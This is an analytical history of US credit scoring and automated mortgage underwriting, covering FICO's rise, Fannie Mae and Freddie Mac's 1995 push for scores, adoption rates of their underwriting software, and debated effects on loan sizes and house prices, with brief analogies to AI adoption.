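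The evidence that scoring was more accurate than human judgment was also weaker than its advocates implied. Rona-Tas cites a review from 2000 of 136 studies that compared statistical predictions with those of experts. Models did better in up to half of the studies and experts in up to one in seven, with little difference in the rest. Only five studies concerned economic matters. Models did better in four of those, but only marginally in two of the four. When minority groups asked whether scores predicted default, the industry answered that scoring had not reduced minorities' share of loans and had sometimes raised it. Rona-Tas points out that this addressed their underlying concern but did not answer their question.

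### How far scoring had spread by 1979

In 1979 Bill Fair told Congress that lenders used scoring in 20% to 30% of all credit decisions, a figure Kiviat takes from the hearing record. According to the Federal Reserve's 2007 report, most of the largest commercial banks, finance companies and card issuers used scoring systems by the end of the 1970s.

Fair's figure is the share of credit decisions that used scoring, and the Federal Reserve's is a rough share of large firms that used it, so both can be right. A large bank could score its card applicants and still have underwriters decide on its mortgages, and small lenders mostly did without scorecards. Fair was also selling scoring, and the Federal Reserve gave no percentage. Even by Fair's estimate, people still made at least 70% of credit decisions without scoring while most of the leading firms used it.

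### Whether the law caused it

Rona-Tas dates the rapid spread of scoring from 1974, the year of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981), attributes lenders' interest to concern about discrimination and the dramatic growth of consumer debt. Because these coincided, we cannot tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

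The timing is evidence against the law being the main cause of scoring's spread. Lenders had no official definition of a sound scoring system until 1977, only two or three years before most of the largest lenders were scoring applicants. Montgomery Ward took two years to go from its first contract to its first scorecard, so many large lenders had probably begun before 1977. Connecticut Bank and Trust had a scorecard for credit cards as early as 1970. Some lenders may have acted on the Federal Reserve's proposal, but it was published in 1976, only a year earlier.

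Mortgages provide a better test of whether lenders adopted scoring mainly to defend themselves against discrimination claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers mortgages as well as cards, and mortgage lenders had also been subject to the Fair Housing Act since 1968, so they had at least as much reason as card issuers to adopt scoring for that purpose. They did not adopt it until the mid-1990s, which suggests that the law was not enough by itself. The comparison does not rule out an effect of the law, because mortgages differ from cards in other ways, including the house that secures the loan.

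The growth of card lending fits the pattern better. Bank card use more than doubled over the 1970s, largely as a substitute for small installment loans. Each account earned the issuer little, so issuers could not afford to have staff spend a week on every application. Lauer also explains the shift this way, telling Marketplace that it took too long for a person to vet each application as demand surged. But card growth was partly a result of scoring. Rona-Tas argues that cards had grown only modestly since 1958 because screening was slow and expensive, and that scoring made them cheaper to issue. The share of US households with a general-purpose card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998.

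There is less evidence that cheaper computing persuaded lenders to adopt scoring. Clerks could still total a scorecard by hand. But computers made scorecards quicker to build, and large stores had turned to scoring after computerizing their billing. The supply of scorecards also improved, as Fair Isaac had a competitor from 1974.

According to Rona-Tas, vendors sold scoring mainly on its accuracy, not on the protection it gave against lawsuits, which would be odd if most buyers wanted protection. Most plausibly, card lending created the need for scoring and the law made it safer to adopt. A clear legal standard for AI may likewise speed adoption most where firms already make many small, similar decisions. Where they do not, as in mortgage lending in the 1970s, it may change little for years.

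### From local bureaus to national files

Through the 1970s most scorecards relied on a lender's own records, because credit bureau files were limited and expensive. Local merchants and finance companies had set up the early bureaus to share information about their customers. The bureaus formed a trade association in 1906 to exchange information across the country, but even in the 1960s the largest covered only a few cities.

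According to the Federal Reserve, stores began selling to customers far from their local branches, people moved more often, and banks that issued cards across whole regions needed information about applicants in places where they had no office. Computers made it possible to serve these lenders, but many small credit bureaus could not afford them, and the industry consolidated. A national system emerged in the late 1970s and 1980s, and Equifax, TransUnion and TRW, whose bureau is now Experian, came to dominate it. At first, each tended to collect much of its information from a particular part of the country.

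The merged files were also easier to use in a statistical model. Bureaus adopted standard codes, such as marks for payments 30, 60 or 90 days late, so that thousands of lenders could report in the same form. Early computers had little memory, and bureaus kept facts such as the number of cards a person held but dropped impressions of how responsible the person seemed. Regulation B required lenders that reported on a married couple's shared account to do so in both names, which gave many wives a credit history of their own.

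By the late 1980s a lender could buy information on people who had never been its customers, including how they had repaid other lenders.

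## 1989 to 1995: one score for all lenders and the mortgage agencies' decision

Once the bureaus had national files, Fair Isaac could build a scorecard from their records and sell the results to any lender. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, whose author used to work for Fair Isaac, the company first built a score from bureau data alone in 1984, for First National Bank of Kansas. In 1989 it released a general-purpose version, the FICO score. In 1995 the mortgage agencies urged thousands of home lenders to use it, although home lenders had done without scoring since 1958.

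### The FICO score

Analysts build generic scores much like custom scorecards, but from bureau files instead of one lender's accounts. Most generic scores factor in bankruptcies, payments 90 days late and the number of credit accounts, according to *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, a Federal Reserve study by Avery, Bostic and colleagues (July 1996). *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring* (Stanton, 1999) describes the FICO score as a prediction of whether a consumer loan will become delinquent within two years.

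The score does not use income or occupation. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, explains that collecting and updating these facts would have been too expensive for the bureaus. To get a score, a lender needs only enough information to find the applicant's file.

The three national bureaus were rivals, but each sold a FICO score, under the names Beacon, Empirica and TRW-FICO. Fair Isaac built a separate model for each bureau's files. One person could have three different scores because the files differed. But the scores shared a scale, which now runs from 300 to 850, so a lender could switch bureaus without learning a new system. Poon thinks this explains why a single brand came to dominate a market where one would expect several.

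In 1976 a custom scorecard cost about $32,000, regardless of how many applicants the lender had. Lenders pay for generic scores per use, and Fintech Takes quotes recent prices of 10 to 15 cents for a card application and 30 to 40 cents for a car loan. At 40 cents, the small-town bank that made 776 loans a year could score that many applicants for about $310. It could also start without 1,500 bad accounts of its own, because the score was built on other lenders' customers, though Regulation B still required the bank to validate the score on its own borrowers later.

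Fair Isaac also no longer had to photograph each new customer's ledgers, so serving one more lender cost it almost nothing. Its annual revenue rose from $18 million when it went public in the late 1980s to $114 million in 1995.

### Why home lending came late

Mortgage lenders already took their rules from the firms that bought their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published thick books of guidelines, and a lender that ignored them might be unable to sell the loan. Duke University's history describes the core of these guidelines as "knock-out rules", such as a maximum for the loan as a share of the home's value. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) gives the usual limits on monthly payments as 28% of income for the mortgage and 36% for all debts. An underwriter could make an exception for an applicant with, say,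 a large down payment, but had no formula for weighing strengths against weaknesses.

Underwriters could not easily learn that formula from experience, because few mortgages default. Avery and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 425,000 mortgages made from 1975 to 1983 and bought by Freddie Mac, of which 2.16% had ended in foreclosure by the end of 1992. At that rate, an underwriter who approved 1,000 loans would have seen about 22 fail, many of them years after the decision. A lender that wanted 1,500 bad loans to build a custom scorecard would have needed about 69,000 mortgages and would have had to wait years for the failures to occur.

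Home loans were also large, so a mortgage lender, unlike a card issuer, could afford to have an underwriter review each one. The lender had more to lose from trusting an unproven method, since the average loss on those foreclosures, before insurance, was 39% of the loan.

Many lenders doubted that a score designed for unsecured debts would predict mortgage default, and academic theory partly supported them. In the leading model of the 1980s and early 1990s, homeowners default when the house is worth sufficiently less than the debt, regardless of their credit records. In the model, someone who loses a job can borrow enough to keep up the payments. Foote and colleagues point out that many people cannot, so a default often takes both a fall in the home's value and a personal setback. A credit record gives some evidence of how well a borrower would cope with such a setback.

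A lender that believed in scoring could not easily adopt it alone. In 1994 lenders shared or passed on the credit risk on nearly three-quarters of home purchase loans. If a lender approved someone with heavy debts because of a high score, it might find that neither mortgage agency would buy the loan. Card issuers could choose their own method, which helps explain why they adopted scoring some 25 years earlier under the same credit laws.

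In the early 1990s, Fair Isaac also planned to enter the market with a mortgage score based on the merged credit reports that mortgage brokers used, which combined several bureaus' files with checks on employment and income. Former employees told Poon that brokers, who earned commission on each loan, could alter these reports by hand. The agencies knew this and would not buy loans underwritten with a score based on these reports.

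### Freddie Mac's research

Freddie Mac had repayment records for mortgages from thousands of lenders. In the early 1990s its researchers began to compare how those loans performed with a wide range of borrower and property data. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, report that Freddie Mac published a study in 1992 showing that general FICO scores had substantial power to predict mortgage default. The company also found that borrowers with scores below 620 were about 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660.

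Mortgage defaults were scarce, but people miss card payments far more often than they lose their homes, so Fair Isaac had plenty of bad accounts from which to build the FICO score. Freddie Mac needed only enough foreclosures to check that the score also ranked mortgage borrowers by risk. Underwriters had always treated the ratio of debt payments to income as central, but researchers found that it was only weakly related to default once they allowed for other factors.

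In 1995 Fannie Mae made the stronger claim that loans with particularly low scores were a small fraction of the total but accounted for about half of all defaults. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, which reported the claim, also put loans scoring below 620 at about 1% of a typical portfolio. These figures probably describe different groups. If 2.16% of all loans default, as in Freddie Mac's records, half of the defaults would be 1.08% of all loans, more than the whole group below 620.

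Freddie Mac turned its findings into a one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet, for Affordable Gold, a program with looser limits on debt and down payments. The underwriter added up "risk units", and the guideline was a total of no more than 15. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower had monthly debt payments above 50.5% of income and a FICO score above 790. The worksheet added 30 units for the debt and took off 16 for the score, for a total of 14. Another borrower had debt payments below 32.6% of income but a score of 640, which added 17 units. The first loan passed and the second failed, whereas a 36% limit on debt payments would have given the opposite result.

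Freddie Mac later tested the worksheet against underwriters. It had bought about 1,000 Affordable Gold loans from one large lender, and its investigators thought the loans broke the guidelines. Staff used the worksheet to score 700 of them in a few hours and rated about half as good enough to buy. Underwriters then reviewed all 1,000, which took six months, and also passed about half, though often different loans. Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of loans that passed, and nine times the rate of payments 30 days late. Loans the underwriters passed did hardly any better than those they failed.

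This is strong evidence for the worksheet, with some limits. The account comes from John Straka, who worked at Freddie Mac. The loans came from a single lender whose underwriters had already approved every one, so the sample left out the applications that were easy to refuse. Freddie Mac bought the loans after 1994, so it cannot have had three years of results when it recommended scores to the whole industry in July 1995. At that point it had statistical studies of past loans.

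### What the agencies asked for in 1995

On July 11, 1995, Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's executive vice president for risk management, sent a letter titled "The Predictive Power of Selected Credit Scores" to the lenders that sold loans to the company. He asked for a "basic" review of the credit history for borrowers with FICO scores above 660 and a "comprehensive" one for those between 620 and 660. Below 620, underwriters were to be "cautious" and examine the history in particular detail. Unless there were extenuating circumstances, they were to treat such a score as a "strong indicator that the borrower does not show sufficient willingness to repay". A score of 720 or more could help justify debts somewhat above the usual limits.

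Fannie Mae sent its own letter on October 24, signed by senior vice president Robert Engelstad, with the same cut-offs. It acknowledged that the method was new and that lenders would need time to adopt it. During this period, it would not use the score alone as grounds to challenge a loan it had already bought. Lenders would soon have to supply borrowers' names and Social Security numbers so that Fannie Mae could look up the scores itself.

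In their 1995 letters, the agencies recommended FICO scores but did not require them. Neither agency set a score below which it would refuse a loan, and both accepted bankruptcy scores, a different kind of bureau score, as an alternative. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* reports that Freddie Mac asked lenders to "supplement" their usual review, and that Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, described the FICO score as an aid to manual underwriting. In November 1995 American Banker wrote that Fannie Mae was encouraging scores and "perhaps eventually requiring" them. Avery and colleagues, writing nine months after the second letter, used the words "strongly encourage". Popular accounts often call this a mandate, as when Fintech Takes writes that the agencies began requiring FICO scores in 1995, but they are wrong about the date.

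Lenders still had good reason to comply. An agency that found fault with a loan after buying it could ask the lender to buy it back. Fannie Mae's promise covered only the transition, and Freddie Mac was already using scores in its quality checks. American Banker concluded that lenders had no real alternative.

The agencies made a score a condition of sale at some point between 1997 and 2009, but none of the sources cited here gives the year. In May 1997 their guidelines still only suggested that lenders use at least two bureau scores, according to *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* (Passmore and Sparks, 1997). By 2009 lenders had to submit scores with their loans to Fannie Mae (Poon, 2009). American Action Forum's *FHFA Credit Scoring Evaluation* (2016) describes FICO scores as required for most mortgages that either agency bought.

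### Four automated underwriting systems

A FICO score covers only the applicant's credit history. Over the same years, several companies built automated underwriting systems that also used data on the property, the down payment and the applicant's income. The developers of the four best-known systems took their rules from different sources.

| System | Owner | Start | Where the rules came from |
|---|---|---|---|
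| AURA | PMI, a mortgage insurer | Under development in the 1980s | Statistics on risk |
| CLUES | Countrywide, a mortgage lender | Introduced in 1993 | Decisions of expert underwriters |
| Loan Prospector | Freddie Mac | Pilot in 1994, released in 1995 | Statistics on loan performance |
| Desktop Underwriter | Fannie Mae | Similar timing | Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines |

AURA gave each loan a risk score from 1 to 100. Mortgage insurers could use such a score because they repay part of a lender's loss when a borrower defaults. Other insurers also automated. MGIC, for example, reported in the mid-1990s that its system approved about 30% of applications and passed the rest to underwriters.

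Countrywide began work on CLUES in 1991 to increase the number of loans each employee could handle, not to change its lending standards. Its developers studied expert underwriters to record how they reached decisions, and found that they followed no fixed sequence of steps and weighed the parts of a file against one another by intuition. This was an early use of artificial intelligence in lending, and other firms tried it too. Foote and colleagues call the approach a dead end. The software was fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry doubted its accuracy, because its builders had given little thought to whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound. Software that copied underwriters perfectly would also copy their mistakes, and underwriters had seen too few defaults to correct them. A modern AI system has the same limit if its developers train it to match professionals' decisions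 and never check how those decisions turned out.

Freddie Mac used its research on past loans to write the rules for Loan Prospector. American Banker's *Freddie Rolls Out High-Tech Underwriting System* reported the system's commercial release, by which time nine lenders, including Citicorp Mortgage, had tested it. (Duke University's history dates both agencies' systems to 1997, which is too late.) The lender entered the loan's details, and the system assessed the borrower's credit and the property within 72 hours. An "accept" meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. A "caution" meant a person had to underwrite it, but the lender might still be able to sell it. Loan Prospector could therefore accept a loan for purchase on its own but could not reject one.

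Freddie Mac kept the rules secret, so lenders learned about them from the results. Two of its researchers publicized the case of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted a mortgage on a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income, far above the usual limit of 28%. With automated underwriting, she was approved in three days.

Fannie Mae had been a leader in software that imitated underwriters, and early versions of its Desktop Underwriter mostly applied the agency's published guidelines faster. The system moved to statistical rules only later. But Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that early adopters mostly chose between the two agencies' systems according to which agency they already sold loans to. If so, many lenders took the less advanced method because it came from their usual buyer, and accuracy probably did not decide their choice.

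### How two buyers set a standard

In the late 1950s Fair Isaac wrote to 50 large lenders about scoring and got one reply. In the 1990s the two mortgage agencies could reach an industry of more than 10,000 lenders with two letters, because lenders depended on them for money to make new loans. Feldman (1996), in *Mortgage Automation Threat*, estimated that the agencies had almost the whole market for creating securities from mortgages that met their standards and had no government insurance. Many lenders also used the agencies' guidelines as a general benchmark of quality for loans they meant to keep.

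Once one agency used scores, the other had a strong reason to use them too. Suppose that 10 of every 100 loans are risky and each agency buys 50 loans, 5 of them risky. If the first agency starts refusing risky loans and lenders send them to the second, the second agency's share of risky loans rises from 10% to about 18%, or 10 loans out of 55. Economists call this adverse selection. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that Fannie Mae adopted scores for this reason, after receiving loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. This account is secondhand, but Fannie Mae's own letter supports it. In that letter, Fannie Mae warned lenders that the loans they sold to it should be no riskier than those they sold to Freddie Mac.

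The agencies could also reward lenders in ways no software company could match. Feldman reports that both agencies waived certain financial commitments for loans processed by their systems, and that Fannie Mae gave volume discounts and rebates. A rival could sell software that applied the published guidelines, but it could not promise that Freddie Mac would buy a loan that qualified only under Loan Prospector's secret rules. Switching would also have been expensive for lenders that had built one system into their daily work.

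A shared score was also useful to the agencies because a lender knows more about its borrowers than a distant buyer does and may be tempted to sell its worst loans. Bhide (2017) argues that scores which lenders use but do not produce reduce this problem, and so make loans easier to sell. The buyer can check the number without trusting the lender's opinion. This may be why Fannie Mae went on collecting FICO scores after its own system stopped using them to assess individual borrowers. Freddie Mac could instead have bought the bureaus' raw data and built its own measure of credit history. Poon found that even Fair Isaac never learned exactly why Freddie Mac chose a ready-made score, but the choice gave lenders and investors a number they could all compare.

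Some executives feared that the agencies would use their software to take business from mortgage lenders, and Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's vice chairman, was the most vocal of them. Critics also worried that scores would lead lenders to refuse more minority applicants, and in 1995 there was no hard evidence either way. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both agencies for written assurances that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a paper from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies. Freddie Mac answered in 1996 with what the paper calls a set of promises.

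Government approval came after the agencies' decision, a year after Freddie Mac's letter. A July 1996 Federal Reserve study found that about one in ten low-scoring borrowers with new government-backed mortgages was behind on payments, compared with one in a hundred high-scoring borrowers. American Banker's *Fed Gives a Boost to Credit Scoring in Home Loans* quoted an analyst who thought lenders could not hope for a better third-party endorsement.

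No law required mortgage lenders to use scores, but the law helped make the two agencies that bought their loans powerful. Congress had chartered the agencies, and Feldman argues that indirect federal subsidies gave them an advantage over competitors. The agencies also bore much of the loss when a borrower defaulted, and they had the records to predict which borrowers would. Regulation B had allowed mortgage lenders to use scoring since 1977, and the FICO score had been on sale since 1989, yet most lenders waited until the agencies asked for it.

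## 1996 to 2004: automated underwriting takes over mortgage lending

Both mortgage agencies had an automated underwriting system on the market by 1995, and lenders had good reason to please the agencies. Even so, in the first half of 1997 lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. Use then rose quickly, and by 2000 more than half of the loans lenders sold to the agencies had gone through the agencies' software.

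### Usage year by year

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected the usage figures from the agencies' annual reports. Each figure is the share of an agency's loan purchases that lenders had processed with that agency's own system, so it doesn't show how many lenders used the system. The last column of the table comes from Freddie Mac (2002), which published yearly totals to mark Loan Prospector's 20 millionth loan.

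| Year | Share of Fannie Mae's purchases processed with Desktop Underwriter | Share of Freddie Mac's purchases processed with Loan Prospector | Loans that Loan Prospector evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | – | 38,248 |
| 1996 | – | – | 203,424 |
| 1997 | 9% | 22% | 528,809 |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% | 2.07 million |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% | 3.03 million |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% | 3.80 million |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% | 7.38 million |
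| 2002 | 60% | 60% | – |

The series has only one agency's figure for each of three other years: 25% in 1996, 64% in 2003 and 61% in 2004. The 1996 figure is higher than either agency's for 1997, so the earliest numbers are probably rough.

Trade journals, citing the agencies' own representatives, printed much higher numbers than the annual reports. They put Loan Prospector's share of Freddie Mac's purchases at 54% around 1997 and over 75% in 1999, compared with 22% and 50% in the annual reports. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that usage varied within each year and that some of the higher numbers were projections. A forecaster who trusted the trade press would have dated the halfway point about two years too early. AI vendors' statements about customer usage call for the same caution.

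The number of loans evaluated is also a poor guide to adoption. Loan Prospector evaluated almost twice as many loans in 2001 as in 2000, but its share of Freddie Mac's purchases rose only from 56% to 62%. Most of the increase in evaluations must have come from more applications, including some for loans that Freddie Mac never bought.

Firms signed up for Loan Prospector well before they used it regularly. Nine lenders and brokerage companies used it when it went on sale in February 1995, and more than 350 lenders used it a year later. Yet lenders had used it to process only 22% of the loans Freddie Mac bought in 1997. By June 2002, more than 14,000 lenders and mortgage brokers used it. In 2003 it processed about 40,000 applications a day, roughly as many as in all of 1995.

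### Why usage leveled off near 60%

Freddie Mac had forecast that Loan Prospector's share would settle at 80% to 85%, and both agencies apparently expected to reach that level by 1999, but neither ever did. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Hits Milestone at Freddie Mac* reported in its June 2002 headline that market penetration might be slowing, but the annual reports show that it had already stopped rising.

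Johnson and Tzur-Ilan attribute the shortfall mainly to private deals. From the late 1990s, both agencies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had underwritten with other systems. Norwest, for example, promised to sell its loans only to Freddie Mac in exchange for permission to use an alternative to Loan Prospector. The usage figures leave out these loans even though software had assessed them. The agencies also kept buying these lenders' loans with high debt payments, so the looser rules spread beyond the two systems.

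The 60% is therefore an upper limit for two products, and it understates the share of loans that lenders underwrote by machine. Usage of the agencies' systems among larger community banks, which were less likely to have their own, was about 85% in 2004, in line with the old forecast. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan do not say whether that figure counts banks or loans. According to a 2006 Credit Slips blog post, also titled *Automated Underwriting*, about two-thirds of all US home mortgages in 2002 went through the agencies' systems or lenders' own. That total includes subprime loans, which lenders made at higher rates to riskier borrowers. Subprime lenders at first showed little interest in the agencies' systems.

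The software did not settle every case within the 60%. In 2002 Loan Prospector accepted 88% of the applications it received, and a person had to underwrite the rest before Freddie Mac would buy them. If the loans Freddie Mac bought had the same acceptance rate, the software settled about 53% of Freddie Mac's purchases (0.60 × 0.88). The true share was probably a little higher, because lenders were more likely to go ahead with accepted loans. An "accept" settled only whether Freddie Mac would buy the loan. The lender could still turn the applicant down, or lend after a "caution."

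Forecasters of AI adoption have the same problem defining adoption. A vendor's market share will understate how far the method has spread if large hospitals or insurers build their own systems. The share of cases that pass through the software will overstate how much it decides if a person still reviews many of them.

### What held lenders back

Price was an early obstacle. In November 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 a loan. Lenders also had to buy equipment and train staff, and a representative of Flagstar Bank, one of the first users, said savings came only after a learning curve. InterFirst, another early user, told a trade journal, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." By 2003 the fee had fallen to about $20 per application, and a lender could resubmit an application up to 15 times with changes such as a larger down payment. The two prices may not cover the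 same services, but that would not explain so large a drop.

Lenders saved the most when they ran the system at the point of sale, while the borrower was still applying. Those that only added the software to their old process paid the fee and kept most of their old costs. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reports a Fannie Mae study in which retail lenders that used the system at the point of sale saved about $1,300 a loan. Fannie Mae was selling one of the systems, so the figure may be generous, but even half that saving would have covered the 1995 price. In 1997, trade writers found that many lenders were not using the software at the point of sale, partly because it did not connect to their other office systems. Each agency's proprietary data format made the connection harder.

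Fannie Mae would not buy a loan based on an "accept" from Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, and Freddie Mac would not honor an approval from Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. A lender that wanted to compare the agencies' offers had to run each loan through both systems and pay twice. Most lenders chose one system or kept underwriting by hand. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60% of its loans to Fannie Mae, said that having two systems was impractical and adopted Desktop Underwriter first. Choosing a system also tied a lender more closely to one buyer, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think this may have led some lenders to delay adopting one.

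The agencies had jointly pushed lenders toward credit scores, with the same cut-offs and a scale that worked for both. A standard-setter speeds adoption by making one method safe to choose. The agencies' competing underwriting software instead discouraged adoption, because the two systems were incompatible and lenders had a reason to delay.

Some of the hesitation came from doubt. According to *Automated Underwriting*, a 2003 paper by the Freddie Mac researchers Gates, Waldron and Zorn, people asked when the systems appeared whether they would work, be accurate or raise costs. Few lenders could test accuracy for themselves, because the rules were secret and mortgages take years to default.

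### The 1998 refinancing boom

Loan Prospector evaluated nearly four times as many loans in 1998 as in 1997, and its share of Freddie Mac's purchases rose from 22% to 36%. The equivalent share at Fannie Mae more than doubled. Interest rates had fallen, and homeowners rushed to refinance.

In a refinancing boom, a lender may receive far more applications than its underwriters can read. During the boom of 1992 and 1993, Gates and colleagues write, borrowers had trouble reaching lenders by phone, and loans took an average of two months to close. Lenders had traditionally hired large numbers of underwriters for these periods, but software could take on extra applications immediately. Countrywide's developers said that a serious shortage of qualified underwriters had prompted the company to build its own system. One lender that had found no net saving from Loan Prospector in ordinary times conceded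 in 1996 that the agencies' systems could cut its costs in "volatile periods."

Nobody has tested how much of the rise the boom caused. The timing fits and lenders had a clear motive, but Loan Prospector's volume had already grown more than fivefold in 1996 and 2.6-fold in 1997. Around 1997, Fannie Mae also made Desktop Underwriter more useful by giving it statistical rules similar to Loan Prospector's. The share kept rising in 1999 and 2000, after the boom, which suggests that lenders kept the software once they had paid to install it and trained their staff.

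The earlier boom caused an equally bad shortage of underwriters, but it could not speed adoption because neither agency had a system to sell yet. It encouraged companies to develop systems, and the 1998 boom encouraged lenders to use them. A sudden shortage of professionals, such as doctors during an epidemic, might likewise speed the use of AI, provided that a system is already on sale and some firms have learned to use it.

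### Decisions in minutes, closings four days sooner

By 2003 Loan Prospector returned a result within two minutes for a task that had taken days or weeks. The effect on borrowers' waiting times was much smaller. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured it by matching each early user of either system with three similar lenders that were not early users and comparing how processing times changed after 1994.

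Loan Prospector's early users closed home purchase loans 3.6 days faster than the matched lenders, and Desktop Underwriter's early users closed them 3.0 days faster. Refusals sped up more, by 11.3 and 6.2 days respectively. A home purchase also needs work that the software did not do, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude that underwriting was probably a modest part of the total time. Trade writers in the mid-1990s had projected much larger savings.

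Refinancing sped up far more than purchase lending. Foote and colleagues found that the time to close a standard refinance fell from about two months in the early 1990s to less than 30 business days by the end of the decade. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019), a later version of the same study, shows that most of the fall came between 1995 and 1998 and that purchase loans had no similar trend. Home buyers and sellers often choose a closing date to suit their moves, so faster underwriting may not bring the date forward.

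Automated underwriting cannot explain all of the improvement in refinancing. Even in 1998, lenders used the new systems for only 22% to 36% of the loans the agencies bought, so other computerization probably contributed. Some of the gain was temporary. After the housing bust, the agencies made lenders buy back more faulty loans, the government added disclosure rules, and by 2018 a refinance took about 50 days.

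AI systems that read a scan or an insurance claim in seconds may have similarly modest effects on waiting times if the other steps stay the same.

### Larger loans

The new rules changed lending more than the faster processing did. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separated the two effects by comparing Loan Prospector's nine first users with Desktop Underwriter's 17. Both groups automated at about the same time, but until about 1997 only Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules, while Desktop Underwriter applied Fannie Mae's old ones. The effect of the new rules is therefore

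(change among Loan Prospector's users) − (change among Desktop Underwriter's users)

with the change measured from before 1994 to after it. The comparison would mislead if lenders with a taste for riskier loans had chosen Loan Prospector. But lenders' choices depended mainly on which agency they already sold to. When the researchers predicted each lender's system from its 1992 sales, ignoring what it actually chose, the results hardly changed.

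Their data do not include borrowers' other debts, so they counted loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income. At 1995 interest rates, with a 20% down payment and typical taxes and insurance,

debt payments as a % of income ≈ other debts as a % of income + 11 × (loan ÷ income)

Payments on a loan of 2.5 times income take 27.5% of income. A borrower who also spends 8.5% on other debts reaches 36%, the usual limit under manual underwriting. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers far above that limit, in one reported case at 72%.

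Loans above 2.5 times income made up 22% of the early users' lending. The new rules raised that share by about two percentage points, or roughly a tenth. The average loan, which had been about twice the borrower's income, grew by 5% of income, so someone earning $50,000 borrowed about $2,500 more. The effect was no larger for low-income borrowers than for others. It was close to zero for loans that had to meet other rules, such as those sold to Fannie Mae or insured by the government. This is evidence that the software's rules caused the increase.

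The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024), an earlier draft of the same research, estimated the increase in high loan-to-income lending at around 30%, three times the figure in the 2026 revision.

These larger loans were not necessarily mistakes, since Freddie Mac's researchers had found that the ratio of debt payments to income only weakly predicted default. But lenders that kept to the 36% limit had also unintentionally restrained how much buyers could bid for houses.

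### House prices and the dispute over the speed of adoption

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan then asked whether house prices rose more where Loan Prospector's early users did more business. They measured those lenders' share of each ZIP code's mortgages in 1993, before the lenders had the system, and compared ZIP codes within the same region, 6,426 in all. By 1996, prices were about 1.8% higher in ZIP codes where that share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher.

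Prices in the more exposed areas had not moved differently before 1994. Exposure to similar lenders without the system had no effect, nor did exposure to Desktop Underwriter's first users. Automation by itself therefore does not seem to have raised prices. The best explanation is that Loan Prospector's rules let buyers borrow more, so they bid more for the same houses.

Foote and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2018. They agreed that the new systems loosened limits on debt payments, but they found no large effect on house prices. If looser credit drove prices up, they reasoned, prices should rise most in low-income ZIP codes, where more people had previously been unable to borrow enough. They estimated for each year how closely house prices followed local income within a city:

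ln(price) = city average for the year + β × ln(local income)

β falls if prices in poorer areas catch up, but it stayed flat from 1996, when the study's price data begin, until 2002. According to the study, prices might not have responded because owners sold rented homes to people who wanted to live in them, which added to the supply. From 1997 to 1999, about 247,000 more homes a year moved from renting to ownership than the other way. Before 1993, the net flow was toward renting. The 2019 version of the study leaves this price test out of its main text.

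Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that credit grew for borrowers at all income levels, so prices would not need to rise faster in poor areas. They also object that Foote and colleagues relied partly on assuming that lenders adopted the systems immediately. The 2018 paper does say that lenders embraced the systems "so quickly," and it treats the flat line in the late 1990s as evidence against "significant and immediate effects."

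A simple calculation from the usage table shows why this assumption matters. In the calculation, each lender's adoption raises prices in equal steps over the following three years and then stops raising them. If every lender had adopted in 1995, the whole effect would have appeared by the end of 1998, and little change in prices by then would rule out a large one. If adoption instead followed the average of the two agencies' usage shares, with all usage up to 1997 counted as adoption in that year, less than a tenth of the effect would have appeared by the end of 1998, about half by the end of 2000, and nearly all by the end of 2003. A test ending in the late 1990s would therefore miss most of the effect.

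The annual reports show that lenders took several years to adopt automated underwriting, which supports Johnson and Tzur-Ilan on speed, but they do not show how much prices rose. The two price tests hardly overlap in time, since Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured prices from 1993 to 1996 and Foote and colleagues had no ZIP code prices before 1996. The two studies' evidence on income also conflicts. Foote and colleagues found that mortgage size came to depend less on income in the 1990s, which suggests that poorer borrowers gained more.

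The local estimate is much stronger evidence than the national one because it compares places that were more and less exposed to the same change. If every 4.4 points of market share added 1.8%, usage of 60% would give a rise of about 25%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan allow for smaller effects where builders can easily add homes and get 16% between 1993 and 2005. They assume that late adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that lenders could find the extra money without raising interest rates, and they warn that these are strong assumptions. Foote and colleagues see a smaller role for the technology and think that optimism about house prices drove the boom, though automated lending may have made it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on that optimism.

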